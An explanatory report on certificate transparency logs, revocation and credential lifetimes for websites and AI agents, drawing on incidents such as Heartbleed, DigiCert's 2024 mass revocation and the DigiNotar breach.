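A newer design, the static log, publishes the tree as ready-made files, which are much easier to store and copy than a database that answers queries. Static logs usually add entries within about a minute, as John Schanck noted in the discussion *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard* (Valsorda, 2026). At first Chrome still required a promise from one older log, in case the new software failed everywhere at once. DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, proposed dropping that requirement once several operators ran static logs on different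 software, and Chrome's current policy no longer includes it. Let's Encrypt planned to shut down its older logs in February 2026 (Aas, 2025, *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*), and its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* page now lists only static ones.

The next design, the Merkle Tree Certificate, merges the log with the certificate. The authority can sign one tree head for millions of certificates, and each website presents an inclusion proof. This saves space, which matters because post-quantum signatures are large. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) says it is "impossible" to issue such a certificate without putting it in a public tree. That is true only if browsers insist on signatures from other parties, since a thief with the authority's key could build a private tree whose certificates browsers would otherwise accept.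 DeBlasio's *Welcome to mtcs@* (2026) says Chrome plans to require a second signature, from a mirror run by a separate organisation. Ivezic's *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI* (2026) reports that Apple's policy is stricter, requiring three cosignatures and limiting validity to seven days.

Cloudflare expects to issue post-quantum website certificates from early 2027 and has applied to four programmes that decide which authorities software will trust (Zorz, 2026, *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027*). The move to these certificates has become more urgent. Chrome will stop trusting authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027 (Stephanie, 2026, *Google Chrome sets March 15 deadline for major cryptographic overhaul*). Logs built to the 2013 design sign with either P-256 or RSA. If either algorithm were broken, attackers could forge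 promises to record certificates in the logs that use it.

### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

A 2025 case involving the address 1.1.1.1, which belongs to Cloudflare's public DNS resolver and is used by millions of devices, is a good test of whether logging leads to detection. Cloudflare was an unusually well-equipped victim because it runs transparency logs and sells a service that warns customers about unexpected certificates.

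Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). Fina said they were internal tests and that someone had entered the wrong addresses. All twelve were in public logs, but the post on the forum Hacker News that drew attention to the problem appeared on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after the first certificate was issued.

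Fina had already revoked nine of the certificates, some within minutes. The other three were still valid, and the oldest had been usable for 99 days. Cloudflare gave three reasons for missing them:

- Its monitor did not raise alerts for certificates that name an IP address.
- It had so many certificates of its own that staff could not review the alerts by hand, and it had not built good enough filters.
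- Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not turned them on for all its domains.

Even then, staff misjudged two private reports. They began to investigate only after Youfu Zhang (2025) publicly listed the three valid certificates in *Incident Report* on 3 September.

Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. Chrome, Apple, Android and Mozilla did not trust Fina by default, though Microsoft did. Cloudflare called the detection "a lucky one", because most DNS software does not require certificates to be logged and Fina could have left these out of the logs.

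The logs were useful once people checked them. Cloudflare had an initial list of nine certificates 15 minutes after declaring an incident, and later found the other three. Within two days, other people had found a suspicious Fina certificate for 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to Oracle, and several with invalid names. The case shows that a public record can go unread for a long time, even when the victim has the tools to read it, but one case is not enough to estimate how often monitors miss certificates.

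### Logs for agent credentials

At least one agent scheme has a log in operation. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes a registration authority that checks who controls a domain, issues an agent's certificates, and logs each registration, renewal and revocation. A vice-president of GoDaddy, the domain registrar, said that ANS had been in production since November 2025. GoDaddy's public registry shows a summary of each agent's Merkle proof.

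The main weakness of ANS is that checking the log is optional. The draft has three levels of verification, and only the highest, Gold, uses the log. If the log is unreachable, the software falls back on the other checks and records the downgrade. When Larkspur's agent connects to an airline, the airline checks the agent's identity certificate against a private certificate authority, but in the draft's sequence only the connecting agent then consults the log. A thief with the private authority's key could therefore issue a false Larkspur certificate without logging it. To detect this, the airline itself would have to demand proof that the certificate was logged. Chrome's rules do not help, because they exclude private authorities and certificates that identify clients.

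The same company may also run both the registration authority and the log, and Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that it could then forge entries with no independent check. They propose publishing the log's root on a shared ledger, which makes it hard to alter past entries or show different roots to different people. GoDaddy described this public stream as a draft standard in its announcement. Even with the ledger, a false registration would enter the log like any other, and somebody would have to notice it.

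A small operator like Larkspur would probably rely on a paid or volunteer monitoring service. ANS has monitors that compare an agent's live DNS records with the log, but they would not flag a false registration whose records matched. Because only Larkspur knows which registrations it requested, it could give a monitor the fingerprints of its genuine keys and ask for an alert whenever an entry under its domain has a different key. This would avoid most of the noise that defeated Cloudflare. The monitor should be independent of the authority, and Larkspur should test it occasionally by registering a key that is not on the list.

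With Web Bot Auth, Larkspur can already watch Certificate Transparency logs for rogue certificates issued for the website that hosts its key directory. But the logs do not record the agent keys inside the directory, so a hijacker who changed the directory without getting a new certificate would leave no trace in them.

### Short-lived credentials

Credentials that expire quickly are less useful to a thief, but they fill a log much faster. The table assumes 10 million agents, each with one credential at a time, and a log that keeps a year of entries.

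| Lifetime of a credential | Entries per year | Entries per second | Largest inclusion proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 10 million | 0.3 | 768 bytes |
| Seven days | 521 million | 17 | 928 bytes |
| One day | 3.65 billion | 116 | 1,024 bytes |
| Five minutes | 1.05 trillion | 33,000 | 1,280 bytes |

The proofs barely grow as the log gets longer, but a monitor has to read every entry. For comparison, TechnologyChecker's *SSL Certificate Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) cites a count of 10.94 billion website certificates logged in the first quarter of 2026, or about 1,400 a second. Logging five-minute credentials like those in the NANDA design would create about 24 times as many entries.

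Detection would also come too late to block short-lived forged credentials. If Larkspur's monitor reads the log every hour, a forged five-minute credential will usually have expired before anyone sees it. The alert would still be evidence that someone can misuse the authority's key, and the authority could then stop further forgeries.

A reasonable compromise is to log only a longer-lived credential for each operator, which the operator uses to sign short-lived credentials for its agents. The log then stays small, and anyone who forges an operator's credential still has to publish it. However, a thief who stole Larkspur's signing key could sign credentials for fake Larkspur agents without adding anything to the log.

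### What a log reveals about customers

A credential is suitable for a public log if its holder already shows it to strangers. Larkspur's name and public key meet this test. A credential that lets one traveller's agent spend 300 euros does not, nor does one for an agent that works only inside a company. ANS allows private logs within a company or group of partners, but outsiders cannot check them.

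Even a suitable entry can reveal business information. An ANS entry lists the agent's host name, version, operator number and certificate fingerprints, and nobody can delete it later. Every change to the software requires a new version and a new entry, so competitors could follow Larkspur's release schedule. They could also see its mistakes, because an operator that goes back to old code has to register it as a new version and revoke the faulty one. If Larkspur had a separate credential naming each corporate customer, the log would reveal its customer list.

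Website owners have had similar worries. Some of DigiCert's customers used to keep certificates out of the logs for reasons of branding, privacy or network security, and DigiCert now tells them to use private certificates.

The log could publish the domain, larkspur.example, and replace the rest of each name with a hash that includes a random number. Larkspur could then compare every entry under its domain with its own records, while competitors could count its customers but not name them. If the log scrambled the domain as well, Larkspur could not recognise a forgery in its own name.

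### Logs of what agents do

Some proposals use the same Merkle trees to record agents' actions rather than the credentials they receive. In *Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems* (Malkapuram, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025), an agent signs a record of each action, such as approving an invoice, and adds it to a log. The next agent in the chain checks the earlier records and refuses to continue if one is missing. *Right to History* (Jing Zhang, 2026) implements a system that logs what agents do on a person's own computer. With 10,000 entries, its inclusion proofs take 448 bytes, or 14 hashes. The system does not yet prevent someone from showing different histories to different people, and anyone with full control of the computer can rewrite the log.

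An action log would help settle who was responsible if Larkspur's agent bought the wrong ticket. It would not reveal an impostor, who could use a forged credential to sign a consistent record of actions in Larkspur's name. An airline that relies on action logs therefore still needs a log of credentials, and someone at Larkspur needs to read it.

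## Revoking credentials quickly and in large numbers

When Larkspur finds a forged credential in the log, or learns that someone has copied its private key, the authority has to make every relying site stop accepting the credential. Browser makers and certificate authorities have faced the same problem with website certificates for decades and have tried five methods.

### Lists, queries and expiry dates

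**Revocation lists**, which sites download in advance, give each revoked certificate's serial number, the date it was revoked and often the reason. CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the rules that authorities and browser makers agree on for website certificates, give an authority 24 hours to publish a new list after it records a revocation. Lists can grow long because each entry must stay until the certificate's expiry date. If an authority with 10 million agents revoked 2,000 credentials a day and each credential lasted a year, its list could reach 730,000 entries.

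**Online status checks** use the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), in which the browser asks the authority about one certificate and gets a signed answer. This avoids the long list but delays each visit. In 2012 the median successful check took about 0.3 seconds and the mean was nearly a second, according to ImperialViolet (2012), the blog of Google engineer Adam Langley. The authority also learns which websites each person visits. An agent authority would similarly learn which airlines Larkspur's customers were considering. The answer may also be out of date, since the rules let it remain valid for up to ten days.

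**Stapling** moves the query to the website, which fetches a signed answer about its own certificate and sends it to every visitor. This removes the delay and the privacy problem. But a thief can leave the answer out, and most browsers will accept the certificate without it. A thief can also fetch a good answer just before the revocation and keep presenting it until it expires.

A certificate can carry an instruction, called Must-Staple, for browsers to reject it if the answer about its status is missing. Few websites wanted this. Helme explains in *Let's Encrypt to end OCSP support in 2025* that a site using it would go down whenever the authority's status service did.

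**Compressed lists** of revoked certificates come with the browser's updates. For Chrome, Google's engineers collect the authorities' lists and keep only the more important entries. They can leave out the vast majority because most revocations happen for administrative reasons (ImperialViolet, 2014).

The designers of CRLite, a system from 2017, found a way to include every revocation. It uses filters, which are compact tables that always recognise the entries put into them but also match a few others by mistake. Suppose 100,000 of 10 million credentials are revoked and each filter wrongly matches 1% of other entries:

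1. The first filter holds the 100,000 revoked credentials. It also matches about 99,000 valid ones.
2. The second filter holds those 99,000 valid credentials. It also matches about 1,000 revoked ones.
3. The third filter holds those 1,000, and so on until there are no mistakes left.

A credential that does not match the first filter is valid. One that matches the first but not the second is revoked, and one that matches the first two but not the third is valid. Together the filters take up about 240 kilobytes, while a plain list of 16-byte serial numbers would take 1.6 megabytes. But whoever builds the filters must know every valid credential, which requires something like a transparency log. A forged credential that never entered the log could show up as either valid or revoked, depending on chance.

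Short credential lifetimes make revocation less important. If an agent's credential lasts one day, the authority can refuse to renew it and wait for it to expire. Sites only need to check the expiry time, without consulting a revocation list or querying the authority.

### Why browsers accept a missing answer

When a browser asks whether a certificate has been revoked and gets no answer, it can either refuse to open the page or open it anyway, and the second option is called soft-fail. According to Mozilla, browser makers chose soft-fail because these requests, known as OCSP requests, failed so often. The Register (2012) reported that Wi-Fi hotspots were a particular difficulty. A hotel's network may block all traffic until a guest signs in on a secure page, so the browser cannot reach the authority to check that page's certificate. If the browser refused to open the page, the guest could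 not get online.

Soft-fail gives little protection against someone who has stolen a website's key. To use a bank's stolen key, a thief normally has to intercept the traffic between the bank and its customer, for example on a hotel's network. A thief in that position can also block the browser's request for the certificate's status, so the browser gets no answer and accepts the revoked certificate. Langley compared soft-fail to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". Chrome replaced most online checks with its own list of revoked certificates.

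In a 2017 exchange on the CA/Browser Forum's mailing list, Kirk Hall argued for turning revocation checks back on. Hall wrote that even if a tenth of queries went unanswered, warning users in the other nine tenths would make them much safer. Markham (2017) replied for Mozilla in *Certificate lifetimes* by repeating Langley's comparison. Hall's figures would be convincing if answers went missing at random, but a thief who can block the query will block it every time.

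Langley's argument is weaker for agents. The airline checks credentials from its own servers, so an impostor connecting from outside cannot block the airline's query to the authority unless it controls part of the network between the two. Its alternative is to take the authority offline for everyone, which is harder and more noticeable. A soft-fail check is therefore worth more to an airline than to a person on a hotel network. An agent that checks another agent over a public network is in the same position as the browser.

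### The web's move towards expiry

Online status checks (OCSP) are in decline. The CA/Browser Forum has made OCSP optional and revocation lists compulsory. Let's Encrypt switched off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025 (Aas, *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, 2025). Privacy was the main reason, but the service also used considerable resources, handling about 340 billion requests a month at its peak that year. Google's certificate authority postponed its removal of OCSP to 1 May 2026 because some customers needed more time (Google Trust Services, *October 2025*, 2025).

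Certificates are also getting shorter. The current rules set this timetable for public website certificates:

| Date of issue | Longest permitted lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

Apple proposed the reduction in certificate lifetimes. Twenty-five certificate authorities voted for it and five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all supported it. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) argues that revocation depends on several parties acting correctly and promptly, whereas browsers enforce expiry dates very reliably. It adds that a certificate describes the facts on the day of issue, which become less likely to be true over time.

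*6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026) reports that since January 2026 Let's Encrypt has let anyone request a certificate that lasts 160 hours, just over six days. McPherrin calls revocation "an unreliable system" that leaves many users exposed until a certificate expires. The rules do not require certificate authorities to support revocation for certificates this short-lived.

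However, the vast majority of Let's Encrypt's certificates still lasted 90 days in July 2026, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*. Let's Encrypt plans to reduce the maximum lifetime to 45 days by February 2028 but does not plan to make six days the default, because some website owners have not fully automated renewal.

### Heartbleed, 2014

On 7 April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption software OpenSSL. Anyone could use it to read up to 64 kilobytes of a server's memory at a time without leaving a record on the server. Since that memory might contain the private key, the owner of every vulnerable server needed to fix the software, get a certificate with a new key and revoke the old certificate.

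*Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, by Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues, examined certificates from the million most popular domains. Three weeks after Heartbleed was announced, owners had not replaced 73% of the vulnerable certificates and had not revoked 87% of them. Owners also failed to revoke 60% of the certificates they did replace, so a thief could continue to use the old keys.

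The authorities had updated more than 95% of their revocation lists within the previous day, so the lists were not the bottleneck. The number of revocations rose as much as 40-fold after Heartbleed but dropped sharply at weekends, which suggests that revocation was delayed until people were at work to do it. Some of them also made mistakes in their hurry. Netcraft's *Keys left unchanged in many Heartbleed replacement certificates* counted more than 30,000 certificates whose owners revoked and replaced them but kept the same, possibly stolen, key.

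### Let's Encrypt, 2020

A domain's owner can publish a CAA record in DNS, naming the authorities that may issue certificates for the domain. Let's Encrypt sometimes had to check this record again just before issuing a certificate. Because of a bug, if a request contained ten domains that needed a second check, the software checked one of them ten times. According to Let's Encrypt's *2020.02.29 CAA Rechecking Bug* (2020), staff confirmed the bug at 03:08 UTC on 29 February, stopped issuing certificates two minutes later and had a fix in place by 05:22.

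Dealing with the existing certificates took three months. About three million were affected, and the rules required Let's Encrypt to revoke them all by 5 March. It met the deadline for 1,711,396 of them, or 56%. It gave the highest priority to 445 whose domains had records forbidding Let's Encrypt to issue certificates. It did not revoke the other 1,336,893, most of which were still in use on websites.

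Let's Encrypt had first asked Mozilla for an exemption, in a report that Josh Aas filed under the username jaas. Mozilla replied that it did not grant exceptions and that Let's Encrypt had to weigh the harm itself. After the deadline, one of Aas's colleagues explained in the same report why Let's Encrypt had not revoked the remaining certificates. Visitors to the affected sites would have seen error messages, looked for a workaround and found instructions for turning off revocation checks, and few would have turned the checks on again, the colleague wrote. The remaining certificates were then replaced or expired, the last on 29 May.

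The same thing could happen with agents. If an airline's engineers suddenly see thousands of legitimate agents failing the check, they may well switch it off to keep selling tickets, and forget to switch it back on.

### DigiCert, July 2024

DigiCert sometimes checks that a customer controls a domain by asking them to add a random code to its DNS records. In one version of this check, the code has to start with an underscore so that it cannot match a real domain name. DigiCert's software had been leaving out the underscore in some cases since 2019. DigiCert (2024) explains that the chance of a match was practically negligible, but the rules required DigiCert to revoke the affected certificates within 24 hours. DigiCert took five days to revoke all 83,267 of them.

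Rowley (2024), in *DigiCert*, and colleagues described several causes of the delay:

- About 20 hours passed between DigiCert's first public report and its notice to customers, partly because the team with access to the data was not readily available.
- Some customers thought the email was a phishing attempt. Others missed the warning on DigiCert's website because they did not log in.
- Most customers replaced certificates by hand. Some that had automated the process still could not finish in 24 hours.
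- One customer, Alegeus, obtained a court order forbidding DigiCert to revoke its certificates.
- Once DigiCert allowed a delay for exceptional cases, so many customers claimed to be exceptional that staff could not assess the claims. They gave everyone the same extension.

One commenter on the report argued that DigiCert should have revoked the certificates first and told customers afterwards. That would have met the deadline, but some customers ran critical infrastructure, and Chrome's representatives agreed that these customers faced real difficulties. Because the risk of misuse was negligible, taking five days was probably less harmful, but it would have been a bad choice if someone had stolen 83,267 private keys.

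Since December 2025, every authority has had to declare that it has a plan for mass revocation and tests it each year. The tests must not revoke customers' live certificates, so they can show whether staff know the procedure but not whether customers can replace their certificates quickly enough.

An agent authority has an advantage because its customers already run software, so it can require automatic renewal from the first day and have that software check whether to renew early. DigiCert chose a protocol for such checks, ARI, as its main remedy. The authority should also rank credentials by danger, as Let's Encrypt did when it prioritized 445 certificates, and immediately revoke those with stolen keys. If the fault is only in the paperwork, it can issue the replacement first and revoke the old credential once the agent has switched. Its contracts should specify when each approach applies,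 although DigiCert's terms already allowed revocation without notice and did not prevent the court order.

### How long an agent's credential should last

Suppose the authority has N agents, each credential lasts for a time T, and each agent renews when half of that time has passed. If the renewals are spread evenly:

renewals per second = N / (T/2), with T in seconds

longest use of a stolen key = T

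outage that cuts off no agent = T/2

The second line assumes that the authority knows about the theft and refuses to renew the credential. The third follows because every agent has at least half its credential's life left when the outage begins. Once that half has passed, agents stop working at a steady rate until the last one stops at T.

With 10 million agents and 24-hour credentials, the authority handles 10,000,000 / 43,200, or about 230, renewals a second. The table compares 24-hour credentials with other lifetimes, using the three hours and ten minutes of Cloudflare's main outage in November 2025.

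| Lifetime | Renewals per second | Longest use of a stolen key | Outage that cuts off no agent | Agents cut off by the end of a 3 h 10 min outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 67,000 | 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | All |
| 1 hour | 5,600 | 1 hour | 30 minutes | All |
| 4 hours | 1,400 | 4 hours | 2 hours | 58% |
| 8 hours | 690 | 8 hours | 4 hours | None |
| 24 hours | 230 | 24 hours | 12 hours | None |
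| 160 hours | 35 | 160 hours | 80 hours | None |

With one-hour credentials, every agent would have stopped an hour into that outage and stayed out of action for more than two hours. Credentials would have had to last at least six hours and 20 minutes to keep every agent running, so 24-hour credentials would have prevented any noticeable disruption.

Recovery also depends on how long credentials last. With one-hour credentials, all 10 million agents need a new one when the authority returns. If it can handle twice its usual load, it needs 15 minutes to serve them all. With 24-hour credentials, about 2.6 million agents have missed a renewal. With the same proportion of spare capacity, the authority takes another three hours and ten minutes to catch up, but every agent keeps working while it does.

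The table may make short lifetimes look safer than they are. If Larkspur takes three days to notice that someone has copied its key, the thief can use the key for those three days plus any time left on the last credential. Cutting the lifetime from 24 hours to one hour reduces the maximum exposure from 96 hours to 73. If a renewal request needs only the private key, the thief can also renew the credential. The authority could make this harder by requiring something more, such as fresh proof that the requester controls Larkspur's domain.

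A combination works better than either extreme. The authority could issue 24-hour credentials and also publish a revocation list every hour. On a normal day, a stolen key would stop working within about an hour of being revoked. During an outage, sites would keep using the last list they received. Honest agents could keep working for at least 12 hours before their credentials expired, and a thief could use a stolen key for at most 24. The list would stay short because the authority could remove each entry once the credential expired. With 2,000 revocations a day, it would never hold more than about 2,000 entries, or 32 kilobytes of serial numbers.

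This is a good arrangement for booking flights. A bank might prefer one-hour credentials for agents that move money, since a transfer can usually wait for the authority to recover.

### A revocation that reached half the gateways

This arithmetic assumes that a revocation takes effect once it reaches a site. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested that assumption with agents that use tools through gateways. A gateway is a server between an agent and a tool, such as a database, that allows or blocks each call. It stores a copy of the agent's permission, so it must receive notice when somebody withdraws that permission.

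Liu and colleagues divide a revocation into six stages:

- **C0:** The issuer records the revocation.
- **C1:** The sender puts a signed message in its queue.
- **C2:** The receiver acknowledges the message.
- **C3:** The receiver verifies and stores it.
- **C4:** Every gateway starts refusing the agent and returns a receipt.
- **C5:** No forbidden action takes effect at any gateway during a stated period.

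The test system ran on 16 rented machines. Eight were gateways, and the others included an identity server called Keycloak, a file service, a database and two receivers. Receiver A passed revocations to four gateways, and receiver B to the other four. The test consisted of 225 calls, each of which would create a file or a database row. The test driver assigned 113 calls to A's gateways and 112 to B's.

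In each round, the researchers revoked the agent's permission and then made all 225 calls. In the normal condition, every gateway received the revocation and refused every call. In the fault condition, a network rule stopped B from contacting its four gateways but left all other traffic alone. B still acknowledged and stored the revocation, but its gateways did not receive it and carried out all 112 of their calls, or 49.78% of the total. In the recovery condition, the researchers removed the rule, the gateways received the revocation, and all 225 calls failed.

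They ran 30 rounds, then repeated the whole experiment on a second set of 16 machines, and got the same result every time. They counted the effects by inspecting the files and database rows directly instead of relying on the gateways' own reports.

Anyone watching only the first four stages, C0 to C3, would have thought the revocation was complete. Liu and colleagues show that no program can reliably detect such a failure from those stages alone. C0 to C3 can look identical whether every gateway then refuses the agent or one gateway misses the message and allows a call. A program that checks only those stages must give the same verdict in both cases, so it cannot be right in both.

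The 49.78% results from how the researchers set up the experiment and does not estimate how often revocations fail. They decided in advance which gateways B would serve and which calls those gateways would receive, and then cut them off. If B had served one gateway in eight, the figure would have been about 12%. The identical results in all 60 rounds confirm that the system behaved as designed, but they are not 60 independent observations. The experiment also does not show how often such a fault occurs. It used one cloud region, an experimental feature of Keycloak, and connecting software that the researchers wrote themselves.

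Further tests support the basic finding. With different policy software on a single machine, 112 of 225 calls again went through. The researchers also let an existing agent, running on gpt-4.1-mini, choose its own actions in ten tasks. When the revocation reached the gateways, the agent made 31 more calls, and all of them failed. When the revocation did not reach them, the agent made 344 more calls, which caused 145 changes to files and databases. The agent completed few of its tasks, so these results are weak evidence of how a capable agent would behave. Such an agent might do more damage with fewer calls.

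Resending the message may not help, because once B has acknowledged it, Keycloak treats it as delivered and no longer keeps it queued. A retry therefore has to be triggered by a missing receipt from a gateway. In a simulation with 1,000 gateways, Liu and colleagues blocked a fifth of the direct messages and let gateways learn of the revocation by another route. Each gateway then allowed an average of 0.9 forbidden calls, compared with 51 when gateways regularly checked a central log. With half the messages blocked, the average was still only 1.7, but the method used 9.5 messages per gateway, more than the limit of 8.1 the researchers had set beforehand, so they counted it as a failure. An authority might reasonably accept one or two extra messages per gateway to keep forbidden calls this low.

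The damage would also have been limited if the permissions stored in B's gateways had expired after an hour, because the gateways would have refused the agent from then on, even without a revocation message.

### Proving that a revocation has taken effect

Liu and colleagues turned their six stages into a monitoring program. It marks a revocation complete only if every listed gateway has sent a receipt, every expected call has a result, the observation period has ended, and no call succeeded. If a call got through, a late receipt does not make the revocation complete. The monitor classified all eight test cases correctly, only one of which was a complete revocation. A rule that stopped at C3 wrongly marked the other seven complete, and a rule that stopped at C4 wrongly marked five. The researchers wrote both the cases and the monitor, so the test checks that the program works as intended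 but does not measure its accuracy elsewhere.

An agent authority could adapt the method to its 1,000 sites. Suppose it revokes Larkspur's credential at 14:00:

1. It fixes the list of sites, and of servers at each site, that have to respond.
2. Each server loads the new revocation list and returns a signed receipt with the list's hash. The hash shows that the server has the list containing Larkspur's entry and not an earlier one.
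3. The authority revokes a test credential in the same list and uses it to send a harmless request to each site. The request should fail.
4. Sites search their records for anything that Larkspur's credential did after 14:00, such as a booking, and cancel it if they can.
5. The authority reports which sites have confirmed the revocation, and for what period. It names the rest as unconfirmed.

The receipts matter because each test request reaches only one server. If half of an airline's servers have missed the update, ten requests to random servers will almost certainly reach at least one of them. If only 5% have missed it, ten requests will reach none of them 60% of the time, and the authority would need about 59 requests to have a 95% chance of finding one.

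Even perfect results cover only the sites on the list. A site that copied the authority's public key without registering could keep accepting Larkspur's credential until it expired, and the authority would have no way of knowing.

### Undoing a mistaken revocation

The rules for website certificates do not allow an authority to reverse a revocation or suspend a certificate. A revoked certificate must stay on the revocation list until it has expired, so its owner has to get a new one.

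Issuing a new credential is usually the quickest solution for an agent as well, because its new serial number is not on anyone's list and it works immediately. If the authority instead deleted Larkspur's entry from the list, sites with a stored copy would keep rejecting the agent until they refreshed it, as some browsers did for up to four days after GlobalSign's mistake in 2016. Larkspur can keep its old key if the authority is sure that nobody stole it and if sites block serial numbers rather than keys. If there is doubt, Larkspur should create a new key, since the owners who kept theirs after Heartbleed gained nothing from their new certificates.

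When the authority only suspects an agent, it can send a temporary block through its urgent channel and save revocation for confirmed cases. Larkspur's credential works again once the block expires.

A mistaken revocation of many agents is harder to undo, because the authority has to replace every credential. Suppose a faulty script revokes all 10 million. An authority built for one-hour credentials can issue 5,600 a second, so it could replace them all in half an hour. One built for 24-hour credentials, with no spare capacity, would take 12 hours. To finish in one hour, it would need to issue about 2,800 a second, or 12 times its normal load, so an authority that chooses longer lifetimes should pay for that reserve capacity and test it. The authority also needs another way to recognise its customers, because an agent can't use a revoked credential to request a new one.

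## Containing a compromised authority

An authority can repair a mistaken revocation by issuing new credentials, because sites still trust its signature. But after a break-in, sites may be unable to tell its genuine credentials from forgeries, and they have no more reason to trust any replacements it issues. The best-documented example is DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that issued certificates for websites, for government services, and for electronic signatures with the same legal force as handwritten ones.

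### The DigiNotar breach

| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June | An intruder enters through DigiNotar's public web servers |
| 1 July | The intruder reaches the servers that manage certificates |
| 10 July | The intruder issues the first 283 rogue certificates |
| 18 and 20 July | Another 248 follow, in two batches |
| 19 July | DigiNotar discovers rogue certificates |
| 4 August | Large-scale interception begins in Iran |
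| 28 August | A Gmail user in Iran exposes the forgery |
| 29 August | DigiNotar revokes the certificate used in the attack |
| 3 September | The Dutch government takes control of DigiNotar's operations |

The web servers ran outdated software with known security holes. Fox-IT found that the intruder moved from these servers into the office network and then into a protected zone with no direct internet connection. The intruder controlled machines in this zone by relaying remote sessions through other compromised computers, on a channel normally used for secure web pages. Prins (2011) added in Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, that all the certificate servers belonged to one Windows domain, so a single weak password gave access to them all.

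DigiNotar had a daily check that compared new certificates with its customer records, but the check had stopped working. When staff restored it on 19 July, they found 128 rogue certificates and revoked them immediately. They revoked 129 more on 21 July and 75 on 27 July, and by the end of the month they believed they had contained the intrusion. Fox-IT later counted 531 rogue certificates, so at least 199 were still in force after those 332 revocations.

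One of these certificates was valid for every Google address. From 4 August, an attacker used it to redirect people trying to reach Google to a fake site, probably by planting false records in the DNS servers of Iranian internet providers. Many browsers queried DigiNotar's status service about the certificate, and the service returned "good" 654,313 times.

Those queries came from 298,140 internet addresses. This is only a rough guide to the number of victims, because several people can share an address and some older browsers did not send queries. About 95% of the queries came from Iran. Most of the others that Fox-IT sampled came from proxies and similar services that hide a user's location, so nearly all the victims were probably in Iran.

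Google's Chrome browser exposed the attack because it made an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites. On 28 August, 40 days after DigiNotar discovered the first forgeries, a Gmail user posted Chrome's warning on a Google support forum.

### Why DigiNotar could not just revoke the forgeries

DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a hardware security module, and an employee had to activate a key with a smartcard and a PIN before anyone could use it. However, many keys were active throughout the break-in because the servers used them to sign new revocation lists automatically. The intruder, who controlled the servers, could make the module sign certificates with the same keys.

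Fox-IT could rule out misuse for only one of DigiNotar's authorities, CCV, which issued certificates for card payments in shops. DigiNotar said that CCV's smartcard had stayed in a vault the whole time. It had no record of when anyone had used the other authorities' smartcards.

The intruder had taken over all eight certificate servers, which also held the logs and databases of issued certificates. Somebody had deleted some of these records. On the server that issued government certificates, the log had an eight-hour gap on 2 July. A suspicious entry could still show that something was wrong, but because records had been deleted, the absence of such entries could not rule out a problem.

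DigiNotar needed a certificate's serial number to revoke it, but the logs recorded only names. Fox-IT could not find the serial numbers for 198 of the 531 rogue certificates. The Google certificate was also missing from DigiNotar's management software, so after a victim published it, staff had to create a second certificate with the same serial number and revoke that one.

Even the count of 531 forged certificates is a minimum, because Fox-IT recognised them by their unlikely names, such as www.cia.gov and "VeriSign Root CA". A forgery in the name of an ordinary Dutch company would have looked legitimate.

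On 1 September, DigiNotar changed its status service to return "revoked" for any serial number missing from its customer records. This blocked unknown forgeries whenever a browser queried the service and got a response. But Fox-IT warned that the intruder might have been able to copy a genuine certificate's serial number and dates and change only the key. The new service would have approved such a copy. Because the dates could be false, even a certificate that appeared to predate the break-in was suspect.

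The only safe course was to reject everything from the affected authorities. Piet Hein Donner, the interior minister, told parliament on 6 September that there might be only 2% uncertainty, but that this was enough for the government to treat the certificates as completely unreliable (Tweede Kamer, *Vragenuur*, 2011).

### Moving Dutch public services to other certificates

DigiNotar never told the Dutch government about the break-in, according to a ministerial letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. The government heard about it from Germany's computer emergency team on 29 August. On Friday 2 September, Fox-IT's early results showed that the intruder had reached the server for government certificates, and ministers decided to intervene. That night they took over DigiNotar's certificate systems to manage the move to other certificates, they told the Tweede Kamer (2011).

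The Dutch tax service and DigiD, the login for public services, both used DigiNotar's certificates. The government kept its websites open because closing them would have been too disruptive, according to Security Management's *Geen zekerheid over veiligheid overheidssites*. The government warned visitors that their browsers might report the sites as unreliable.

Automatic traffic between computers was harder to protect. A person can read a warning and decide what to do, but a program that rejects a certificate usually stops. According to CIO, Donner feared that withdrawing the certificates immediately would block this traffic, so the government chose a "phased and controlled" replacement. It planned to finish the websites within days and the machine connections later.

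The government also asked Microsoft to delay an upcoming Windows update that rejected every authority DigiNotar owned or managed. In *More on Microsoft’s response to the DigiNotar compromise*, Forstrom (2011) confirmed that Microsoft would delay the update in the Netherlands for one week "at the explicit request of the Dutch government". Dutch customers who wanted the update sooner could install it themselves.

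The delay was less dangerous for people using Windows Vista or later. Microsoft had already protected them on 29 August by withdrawing trust from the two DigiNotar roots behind all the forgeries it knew about, so the delay mainly prolonged their risk from forgeries that nobody had found. Users of Windows XP did not yet have that protection.

Even after DigiNotar's own roots were removed, software could still trace some of its certificates to a trusted root, because two other companies, Entrust and GTE, had cross-signed them. Microsoft's *More on DigiNotar Certificates, and September Bulletins* (2011) announced a further update that blocked six of these cross-signed certificates.

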